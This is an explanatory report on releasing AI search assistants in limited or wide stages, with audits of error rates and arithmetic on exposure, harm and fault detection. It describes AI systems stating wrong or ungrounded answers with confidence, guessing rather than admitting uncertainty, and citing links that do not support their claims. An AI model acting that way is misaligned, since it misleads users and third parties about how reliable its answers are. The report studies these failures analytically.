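# Limited and wide release of AI search assistants that make confident errors

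## What AI search is and what it means to release it in stages

AI search is web search that gives the user a written answer above a list of links or instead of one. It retrieves web pages and has a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text) write an answer from them. Google offers AI Overviews, a summary at the top of the ordinary results page, and AI Mode, a separate tab that takes follow-up questions. Perplexity and OpenAI's ChatGPT search work similarly. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes the change as a shift from navigation, in which people choose from a list of sources, to synthesis, in which they read a single answer.

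Some of these answers are wrong, and many of the wrong ones are confident errors, meaning wrong or unsupported answers given without any sign of doubt. Ordinary search results also include plenty of bad pages, but the reader can compare several sources and choose among them. With AI search, the software chooses before the reader sees the answer. The companies know about the problem, and OpenAI tells users that results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect". They have still released these products, sometimes to a small group first and sometimes to a whole country.

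### How a search becomes an answer

The process starts with a step users rarely notice, the trigger rule, which determines whether a search gets an AI answer. Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems rate one as a useful addition to the ordinary results, so many searches produce none. ChatGPT always gives a written answer but doesn't always search the web first. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, it may start a search depending on the question, or the user can select search manually. Without a search, the answer relies on what the model learned in training.

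Next the system turns the user's words into queries. In its guide for website owners, Google says its model generates several related queries and runs them at once, a method it calls query fan-out. In the guide's example, a user wants to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. OpenAI says ChatGPT search similarly rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, which it sometimes sends to other search providers.

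If the assistant misreads the question at this step, every later step works on the wrong problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, means land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. People often leave out such details, and models seldom point out the gap. In the experiment in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models attempted 471 answers to questions that lacked a necessary detail. Of these answers, 52% were wrong, and only 27 noted the missing context or stated what the model had assumed. Wording can also skew the result. Aral and colleagues mention a search for "beneficial effects of nicotine" that returned a list of benefits.

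The next step is retrieval. Google's ranking systems fetch pages from the same index that ordinary search uses. OpenAI said when it launched ChatGPT search that the product draws on outside search providers and on material that publishers supply directly. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding, and its weak point is that the answer depends on what the search brings back. In May 2024 an AI Overview about how many rocks a person should eat drew wide ridicule. In a post that month, *AI Overviews*, Google traced the answer to a satirical article that a geological software firm had republished on its website. Practically nobody had searched for this before and hardly any serious page discussed it, so the satirical article was one of the few matches. Google called this a data void, meaning a question on which the web holds little reliable material. Another AI Overview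 recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza, a suggestion that came from a discussion forum. Pages also go out of date, and a system that uses last year's page to answer a question about this year's rules will give an outdated answer.

The system selects the passages relevant to the question from the pages it has fetched. Google tells site owners they don't need to split their pages into small pieces, since its software can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. But the system can misreport a good source at this step. In an example retold by Aral and colleagues, the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington found a Google AI answer stating that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study behind the answer was real, but it had found that risk in women who opted out of abortion. A reader who trusted the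 study without opening it would have believed the reverse of its finding.

Then the model writes the answer, and it can add claims that none of the pages contains. Aral and colleagues report that Perplexity and the Arc search engine both confidently described "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist, and supplied graphs and bogus references. SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* collected cases in which AI Overviews defined made-up phrases and linked to unrelated sources. In a 2024 post, Google had said that AI Overviews generally do not "hallucinate", or invent plausible claims, because they show only what top web results back up. It said errors usually came from misread queries, misread language on web pages, or a shortage of good information. By the time of SAN's report, Google acknowledged that hallucinations can occur, while pointing out that users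 can check several sources. The later position fits the evidence better, since it is hard to attribute a definition of a made-up phrase to a misread page.

Links come last, and they guarantee less than they appear to. Google says that its models identify further supporting pages while generating a response, so a linked page may not be the source of the sentence it accompanies. An answer is ungrounded if its linked pages do not fully support it. It may still be true, but the reader cannot confirm it by clicking the links. Some answers have no links. Aral and colleagues found references in only 50% of Google's AI answers to questions about Covid, compared with 92% on other subjects.

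### Why weak evidence does not soften the wording

People with thin evidence usually say so, but the training of language models encourages them to guess. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain why with the example of an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by leaving the question blank, so guessing always gives a better expected score. Most of the tests developers use to compare their models are scored this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

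The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right loses eight points on average. Under the usual marking, adding search does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores better than a blank whenever the search finds nothing clear.

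Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which adds to the effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. The result is visible in *Wrong with Confidence*, where 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often, at 64.0%, but 40.2% of unhedged answers were also wrong, so a missing hedge was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

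Waiting for better models would help, but it would not remove the tradeoff between answering more questions and making fewer errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, in which case developers can only manage errors and disclose them. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The two claims are compatible, because the second system avoids errors by declining nearly everything, and few people would use a search engine like that. So at any given level of model quality, a company that decides how often its product should answer is also deciding how many errors to accept.

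### The steps of release

Companies have several ways to widen access to a product gradually. Few products pass through every step, and the order varies.

1. Internal test: only staff and invited testers use the product, and some of them (red teams) try to make it fail.
2. Waitlist: outsiders apply, and the company admits as many as it wants.
3. Opt-in trial: eligible users can turn the feature on, and it stays off for those who do nothing.
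4. Paid tier: subscribers get it.
5. General availability: anyone who wants the product can use it.
6. Default-on: the feature appears for people who never asked for it.

In a restricted beta, or limited preview, a company releases a feature to a chosen or capped group while testing continues, often through a waitlist. In a staged rollout, the company raises the share of users or traffic in steps, with a check before each step. If a check fails after release, the company can withdraw all or part of the feature, which is called a rollback.

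ChatGPT search went through most of these stages. OpenAI ran a waitlist for a prototype called SearchGPT, then in October 2024 released the finished feature to paying subscribers and people on the waitlist. In December it dropped the payment requirement, as Fortune's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT internet search to all users* (2024) reported, and it later extended access to people who had not logged in. Google's release of AI Overviews ended at a different stage. Its 2024 post describes red-teaming, evaluation on samples of typical queries and tests on a proportion of search traffic before the company released the feature to everyone in the United States.

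The difference between the last two steps matters a great deal for errors, though the two are easy to confuse. Anyone can use AI Mode by clicking its tab, and the click is at least a small sign that they want an AI-generated answer. AI Overviews appear to people who typed something into an ordinary search box, and some of them will not notice that the text at the top of the page comes from a different process than the links below it.

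### Hosted access, and what the label leaves out

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options for releasing an AI system into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system. In a gradual or staged release, the developer releases the system in portions over a set period. With hosted access, people use the model through an interface on the developer's servers, usually by typing something in and reading the output. Cloud-based or API access lets outside programmers connect their own software to the model and sometimes train it further. Downloadable systems run on the user's machines, and fully open systems come with every component, including the training data.

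AI search as the public uses it sits entirely in the hosted part of that scale, so its makers have control that the publisher of a downloadable model lacks. Solaiman notes that a deployer can revoke access in a gated, hosted setting. A search company can also cap use, change the trigger rule overnight or remove a type of answer. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion lost this kind of control when someone leaked the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, 12 days after the release began. The model was still in its hosted stage, and the leaked copies could not be recalled.

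The label "hosted access" covers both a waitlist of a thousand volunteers and a default-on feature in the world's largest search engine. Solaiman treats the choice between gated and public access as a separate one. Two years later, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argued that release decisions determine only whether a system is available. Whether people can use it also depends on resourcing (hardware and cost), technical usability (the skill and software needed to use it) and utility (what people can get out of it, for instance in which languages). A good interface greatly lowers the barrier for people outside the field. The number of users affects how well a company can detect problems and intervene, and competition favours faster deployment with less friction.

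AI search is very accessible because it is mostly free, requires no skill beyond typing, and, with AI Overviews, doesn't require visiting a new site. A useful measure of its release is exposure, the number of AI answers people see in a given period, which can grow a lot while the release label stays the same. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, where Google had already released AI Overviews to everyone, the share of queries that got an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. Over the same period, the number of countries with AI Overviews rose from 7 to 229. At least in the United States, a company that announced its release stages but not its rule for which queries trigger an AI answer would leave out the larger part of what it had done.

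### Misuse and error

Much of the case for limiting access in Solaiman's work concerns people who would use a system to do harm, such as makers of disinformation or deepfakes. The standard example is OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It held back the larger ones at first for fear of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has lately acted on the same reasoning. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario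 Amodei, which says the company paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests.

The main reason to hold back an AI search product is that it is unreliable and ordinary people would believe it. The harm typically happens without bad intent, when someone asks a sincere question, gets a confident error and acts on it. Accepting a wrong AI answer that one could have checked is called overreliance.

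Limiting access serves a different purpose when the risk is error rather than misuse. To prevent misuse, a gate has to keep particular people out, so vetting matters and one leak can undo it. Solaiman warns that users share screens and passwords, which is a serious hole if one of the people sharing wants to write malware. If the product is merely unreliable, a shared password exposes a few more readers to wrong answers. Vetting for good character then achieves little, because wrong answers can hurt honest, well-meaning users. A limit can still reduce the number of wrong answers people see while engineers look for the faults, and it may let developers fill the early group with people who expect mistakes.

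The categories overlap. Google's guide for website owners warns against producing pages to manipulate AI answers, which its spam policy forbids. A person who plants such a page is misusing the web, but the victim is a searcher who believed the result. A waitlist would not stop the person responsible, because planting a page requires no access to the search product.

Limiting an unreliable search product also differs from withholding a model for fear of misuse in that it protects the same people who have to wait. They go without its correct answers as well as its wrong ones. In the misuse case, honest users wait so that a few others cannot do damage.

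## How often AI search is wrong, and what wide use does to the count

Whether it is worth making people wait for an unreliable search product depends on how much harm its wrong answers would do. Multiplying five terms gives an estimate for any period, such as a day:

expected harm = users × AI answers per user × error rate × share of errors acted on × severity

Users are the people who see at least one AI answer in the period. The number of answers each user sees depends on how often they search and on the trigger rule, and exposure is users times answers per user. The error rate is the share of answers that are wrong. The share of errors acted on is the fraction of wrong answers that somebody believes and uses. Severity is the average damage from acting on a wrong answer, in money, days of illness or another suitable unit. Suppose 1,000 people each see ten AI answers, 9% of the answers are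 wrong, readers act on a tenth of the wrong ones, and each such mistake costs $20. That makes 900 wrong answers, 90 mistakes and $1,800 of harm.

Limiting access lowers exposure. A waitlist reduces the number of users, and a daily cap reduces the number of answers each user gets. Neither changes the error rate, because testers use the same model the general public would. Severity stays the same too, since a wrong drug dose is as dangerous to a volunteer as to anyone else. A limit may reduce the share of errors acted on, but only if testers check answers more than other people would.

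The formula uses averages, which mislead when its terms are correlated. If answers about medicines are wrong more often than most and also do more damage, multiplying the overall averages gives too low a figure. Applying the formula separately to each kind of question and adding the results is safer.

### Harm to people who never asked

A wrong answer can hurt someone other than the person who searched. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that, for certain searches, AI Overviews falsely tied two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction and held Google directly liable for the false statements. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls this theory of liability far less ordinary than the falsehood. The court treated the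 overview as Google's own content, not as a list of search results, and rejected Google's argument that people can "dig deeper and verify".

For the publisher, the users in the formula are the people who read the false claim, the share acted on is the fraction who then take their business elsewhere, and the severity is a lost sale. The publisher controls none of these, and avoiding AI search or checking its own sources would not reduce the loss, because it comes from what other people read. It would lose at most 50 customers if 50 people saw the claim, but it could go out of business if 500,000 did.

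Verification is also a weaker safeguard when the question is about an unfamiliar magazine publisher than when it is about the reader's own health. A reader who gets a worrying answer can easily choose another publisher, and has little reason to spend ten minutes checking whether the answer was fair. Limiting how many people see the answer protects the publisher however careful those people are.

### Testing AI Overviews

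The most quoted error rate for AI search comes from a test that the start-up Oumi ran for The New York Times. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, The Star's reprint of the Times's 2026 article, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October and again in February. Between the two rounds, Google upgraded the model behind AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second.

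*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers that OpenAI compiled. A program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the AI Overview, converted it to text and downloaded the passages the overview linked to. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the overview matched the known answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the linked passages supported each claim.

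The results on support were much worse than those on accuracy. Correct but ungrounded answers rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Webb's breakdown shows that these are shares of all answers to the 158 questions on which Oumi could compare the two models, not shares of the correct answers, as the Star reports. Among correct answers alone, the ungrounded share rose from about 42% to about 60%. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 89% to 94%, but that gain could be due to chance in so small a sample. The 19-point rise in ungrounded answers is less likely to be due to chance.

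A typical question asked when Bob Marley's house became a museum. The AI Overview answered 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three linked pages, one did not mention the date, one was inexact, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years, so a careful reader who opened all three still would not have known which year was right.

Google told The New York Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not reflect what people search for. Webb answers the complaint about mistakes fairly well. Google prefers a smaller version of the test with fact-checked answers, but each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about three points of each other. The complaint about unrepresentative questions is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI kept only questions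 that at least one AI model had failed, which raises the error rate. But OpenAI also designed the test for models without web access, which lowers the rate for a product that can look things up.

AI models did nearly all of the grading, and Oumi's staff checked only a small sample by hand. Webb's detailed results for Gemini 3 cover only the 1,609 overviews whose linked passages the program could recover, and 39% of these were both correct and fully supported. Oumi could not see everything Google gives its model, so some "unsupported" claims may have had a source that the overview did not show, or one further down a linked page. Oumi also sells tools for building models like HallOumi. On balance, 9% is a reasonable estimate of the error rate for short, difficult factual questions, but not for Google searches in general.

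A larger audit avoided the benchmark problem by taking its queries from Google Trends, which lists what people are searching for. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. They split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages the overview cited. About 4.1% of the claims conflicted with their sources, and another 7.0% did not appear in the source text the researchers could retrieve.

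These percentages look low next to Oumi's, partly because the unit is different. The 98,020 claims came from roughly 7,600 overviews, or about 13 claims each. At 4.1%, that is about one contradicted claim for every two overviews, although the errors may be concentrated in fewer overviews. The audit also measured faithfulness to sources rather than truth, so a claim that accurately repeated a mistaken page passed. Xu and colleagues found that the sites AI Overviews cite are on average more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, but source quality had little to do with how faithfully the overviews reported them, so better sources alone would not fix the problem.

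### News questions

Audits of news answers have found far higher failure rates, though on harder tasks. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a test of eight AI search tools on tracing quotations. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran it in early 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer.

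Tracing a quotation is an odd use of a chatbot, and some of the publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A tool that could not find the article should have reported that, but most guessed. The researchers had chosen excerpts that ordinary Google search traced to the original within its first three results, so a user could easily have found every article without a chatbot.

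In this test, the paid versions of Perplexity ($20 a month) and Grok ($40 a month) answered more questions correctly than the free versions, but also more incorrectly, because they declined less often. Subscribers therefore got more confident errors, though a company that releases a search product to them first may assume they are getting the safer version.

Later in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a bigger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June, broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, drawn from what their audiences ask, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by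 accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

The 45% in the headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates what the journalists found because it includes answers whose only fault was a missing link or thin context. The 20% is a better error rate for the harm formula. All four assistants had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers, even though Gemini had faults of some kind in 76% and no other assistant had them in more than 37%. Gemini's extra faults were nearly all in sourcing.

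The type of question mattered more than the choice of assistant. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Outdated information was a frequent cause. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three assistants still named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

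Some of the errors misrepresented third parties. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after the convicted man was exonerated, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who rated the answer called this "materially unfair" to the police. Errors can also harm news organisations. In separate BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

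The study has biases that could push its error rate up or down. Each question asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users would add that request, and it may have caused some of the sourcing faults. The broadcasters were also grading how assistants that compete for their audience had handled their work, while pressing regulators to act. But the organisers had to choose the questions well in advance, so fewer covered breaking stories, which assistants handle badly.

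BBC data from two rounds of testing suggest that the assistants improved. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first round partly used paid versions and the second used free ones. The assistants also refused fewer questions, 3% in the first round and 0.5% of 3,113 in the second. A lower error rate prevents fewer wrong answers if the assistants also answer questions they used to refuse.

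The closest thing to a 2026 successor comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established myths. Their mistakes were often small errors in dates and figures. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It had taken the total up to 1 August and subtracted July's arrivals, but not those of 1 August. In mid-September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

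### Right once and right every time

In Full Fact's daily tests, several chatbots asked when England last won a major football trophy correctly answered 2025 on some days and wrongly answered 2022 on others, an inconsistency that a one-off test cannot show. The Star reports that AI Overviews can also answer a query correctly and then get the same query wrong seconds later. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that the sources AI Overviews draw on vary more between two runs of the same query than ordinary Google results do.

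*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, has 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants. These figures do not carry over to AI search, because the models worked without web access or other tools, 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, and the researchers started from questions that some model had already failed. But any test that asks each question once, as the Tow Center's did, can also produce higher scores than the models would get if they had to be right consistently.

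A test that asks each question once can't distinguish a search product that always fails on the same questions from one that fails at random. Suppose two products each get 9% of answers wrong in such a test. The first fails on the same 9% of questions every time, while the second has a 9% chance of failing each time it answers any question. If testers ask every question four times, the first is right all four times on 91% of questions and the second on only about 69% (0.91⁴).

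Suppose a stubborn product always gets the same 9% of questions wrong, and an erratic product gets any given question wrong 9% of the time. Over many searches they produce about the same number of wrong answers, so an error rate measured by asking each question once is good enough for the harm formula. But if 100,000 people ask the stubborn product a question it fails on, all of them read the same error. If they ask the erratic product, about 9,000 do. A publisher that the erratic product calls a scam in 9% of answers could look itself up, see nothing wrong and never learn why customers were leaving. Engineers trying to reproduce a complaint could miss the error in the same way.

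### From a percentage to a number of answers

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If every search included an AI answer and 9% of those answers were wrong, Google would show about 51 million wrong answers an hour. If only half of searches included one, it would show about 26 million. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, also assumes half and estimates 616 million a day.

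For comparison, a restricted beta with one million people who each ask three questions a day would produce 270,000 wrong answers a day at the same error rate. The table shows how quickly a default-on search engine reaches that number.

| Share of searches with an AI answer | Wrong answers an hour | Time to match one day of the beta |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 19 seconds |
| 50% | 26 million | 38 seconds |
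| 13.7% | 7 million | 2 minutes 18 seconds |

The lower two rows reflect a disagreement about how often AI Overviews appear. Grossman and colleagues got one on 51.5% of 5,000 queries that they consider representative of real users. Xu and colleagues got one on 13.7% of trending searches. Much of the gap comes from how the searches are worded, since trending searches are often just a name or a few keywords. In Xu and colleagues' data, 64.7% of searches phrased as questions produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches. According to WashU (2026), the researchers' university, the rate for searches not phrased as questions rose from 9.9% for a single word to 38.7% for six words or more. The Star's figure of "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour would require AI Overviews to appear on roughly two-fifths of searches or more, which is plausible but not established.

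The 9% is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from questions that OpenAI selected for difficulty, and many real searches are easier or have no factual answer, such as a search for a bank's login page. The calculation also includes every answer Google displays, whether or not anyone reads it or acts on it, and a wrong museum date counts as much as a wrong drug dose. On the other hand, the 9% could be too low, because Oumi judged only whether the overview answered the question correctly. An overview with the right answer and a false detail beside it counted as correct.

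The count also lacks a baseline. The Decoder objects that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results. The harm that matters for a release decision is the number of wrong beliefs people form with AI answers minus the number they would have formed without them. Subtracting the second number could shrink the total a great deal, and for some questions it could show a net benefit. For tracing quotations, where ordinary search already worked, it would change the total very little.

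At half coverage, the search engine gives out about 2,300 times as many wrong answers as the beta. This ratio would hold even at a much lower error rate, because the comparison uses the same rate for both. Improving the model has a far smaller effect. In Oumi's test, the upgrade to Gemini 3 cut the error rate by two-fifths, from 15% to 9%.

Limiting the release protects people outside the beta but does little for each tester. Testers receive an average of 0.27 wrong answers a day each, and someone who asks 21 different questions in a week has an 86% chance of getting at least one. Google reported more than 2 billion monthly users of AI Overviews in July 2025. Spreading 616 million wrong answers a day over 2 billion people gives about 0.3 each, almost the same as in the beta.

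### One in seven million

In its May 2024 post on the rocks and glue answers, Google said it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries on which AI Overviews appeared. This figure counts overviews containing something "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative", so it leaves out ordinary factual errors such as the wrong opening year for a museum. At Oumi's later error rate of 9%, 7 million answers would include about 630,000 wrong ones. The two rates could both be accurate because they measure different things.

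The denominator is also different, because the rate is per unique query and the formula needs the number of times people see an answer. A unique query counts once however many people type it, so a dangerous answer that 200,000 people saw would count as a single violation. Counting by views could raise or lower Google's rate. It would fall below one in 7 million if the violations mostly occurred on strange questions that hardly anyone asks, as the post suggests the odd answers generally did.

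According to the post, AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows an extract from a web page at the top of the results. The post gave no error rate for either.

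## What a limited test can find and what it misses

Google's figure is one policy violation in every 7 million unique queries, so a small beta would probably never produce one. A company can use simple probability to calculate how many answers its test must generate to find such a rare fault before the public does.

### How many answers it takes to see a fault

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of answers and each answer is independent of the rest. One answer escapes the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* answers in a row escape it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the fault appears at least once is therefore:

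chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Ten thousand testers who each ask three questions a day receive about 200,000 answers in a week. If one answer in a million tells the reader to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, there is about an 18% chance that at least one tester gets that answer during the week. A week-long test would therefore probably miss the error.

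For a 95% chance of seeing the fault, (1 − *p*)^*n* has to fall to 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, this is close to 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Finding a one-in-a-million fault takes about 3 million answers, or 100 days for the 10,000 testers. Finding a fault that occurs once in 7 million answers would take them nearly two years.

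The rule also gives an upper limit on the rate of a fault that never appeared. After *n* answers without the fault, its rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so the clean week only rules out rates above about one in 67,000. Drug researchers use the same limit for side effects that no trial patient had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The best-known warning against taking zero events to mean zero risk comes from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

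The ceiling on the error rate is much higher for any one kind of question, and even a large beta may test the riskiest subjects very little. If 1% of the 200,000 answers concern medicines, the test contains only 2,000 of them, and finding no dangerous faults in those would still leave room for one in every 670 medicine answers.

Repeated questions also weaken the test. If a product always fails on the same questions, *n* is closer to the number of different questions than to the number of answers.

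Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to forecast risk across a much larger set of questions. They estimated how likely each test question was to produce a bad output, even if it had not yet done so, and extrapolated from the ten riskiest. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method suits faults that engineers can specify in advance, such as giving a recipe for chlorine gas. To forecast factual errors this way, they would need to know the right answer to every test question.

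### What a smaller audience saves

A company can learn from a fault in a test only if someone reports it. Suppose the company investigates after *k* reports of the same fault, and users report a share *r* of the bad answers it causes. On average, *k*/*r* bad answers occur before the company investigates. If it waits for five reports and users report 1% of bad answers, an average of 500 bad answers come first, whether the product has ten thousand users or a billion.

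The size of the audience determines how long that takes. At 1 million answers a day, a one-in-a-million fault produces one bad answer a day and the alarm comes after 500 days. At 100 million answers a day, it comes after five. The audience also determines what happens between the alarm and the fix, because the fault goes on producing bad answers at the daily rate. If *N* is the number of answers a day and *d* the delay in days, then:

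total bad answers = *k*/*r* + *p* × *N* × *d*

| Fault rate | Answers a day | Time to alarm | Bad answers before alarm | Added by a two-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million | 500 days | 500 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million | 5 days | 500 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 12 hours | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 million | 7 minutes | 500 | 200,000 |

A small test is slow to find rare faults, while a large launch finds them fast but produces many more bad answers for every hour a fix is delayed. For the rare fault, the large launch produces 700 bad answers and the small test 502, but the large launch leads to a fix more than a year sooner. For the common fault, the large launch produces 200,500 bad answers and the small test 2,500. Limiting access therefore helps most against common faults, and the ordinary confident errors of AI search are very common. It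 helps much less against rare, serious faults. In a three-month beta at 1 million answers a day, the one-in-a-million fault would occur about 90 times and, on average, lead to less than one report.

The 1% is an assumption, though a reasonable one. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied 372 developers who used the coding assistant Cider Chat over nine weeks and found that they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 0.6% of its responses. Annoyed users may click more often, but they won't be annoyed by a wrong answer that looks right. If users report one bad answer in a thousand, the 500 becomes 5,000.

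The calculation also assumes that somebody sorts the complaints by fault. Suppose engineers watch only the total, and a fraction *b* of answers, say one in a thousand, draws complaints for unrelated reasons. The fault would stand out only if it added about three standard deviations to the expected count. That takes roughly 9*b*/(*rp*)² answers, or 90 trillion for the one-in-a-million fault, which is too many for any search engine. The company therefore needs people or software to read the complaints and notice when five describe the same fault, and somebody must then act on them. Complaints from India about an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot did not prevent its wider preview.

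### Who the testers are

Both formulas are based on testers being a random sample of the public, but few restricted betas recruit that way. Suppose one in a thousand answers about drug doses is dangerous. If 2% of the public's questions are about doses, the fault affects one answer in 50,000. If testers are mostly technology enthusiasts and only 0.1% of their questions are about doses, it affects one answer in a million. These testers would need twenty times as many answers as a random sample to have the same chance of finding the fault.

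Staff are the easiest testers to recruit but can be the least representative. In spring 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code, to three changes that had passed its own checks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that internal use did not at first reproduce the problems, and that more staff will use the exact version the public gets. One of the changes, an instruction to keep responses short, passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance.

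Waitlists favour people keen enough to apply, and testers pass invitations to their friends. A company can get a more representative group by choosing at random. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes software that turns each visitor's cookie into a number and shows the new feature only to visitors whose numbers fall within a chosen range. This brings in people who never search for technology news, and their mix of questions will be close to the public's. But they did not volunteer and may not know they are testing anything, so they are less prepared for errors than volunteers. A company that wants to protect users and get a fair sample probably needs to test with volunteers first and then with a random group.

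Even in a representative group, only a minority of people choose to give feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that rated conversations may differ systematically from typical ones. About three-quarters of the ratings in late 2024 were positive.

### Faults that arrive after the test

Some faults take time to appear. Another of the Claude Code changes was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic released the change on 26 March and fixed the bug on 10 April. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use had all missed the bug, partly because it affected only sessions that had sat idle. Testing an AI search product with single questions, however many,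 would miss any comparable fault in long conversations.

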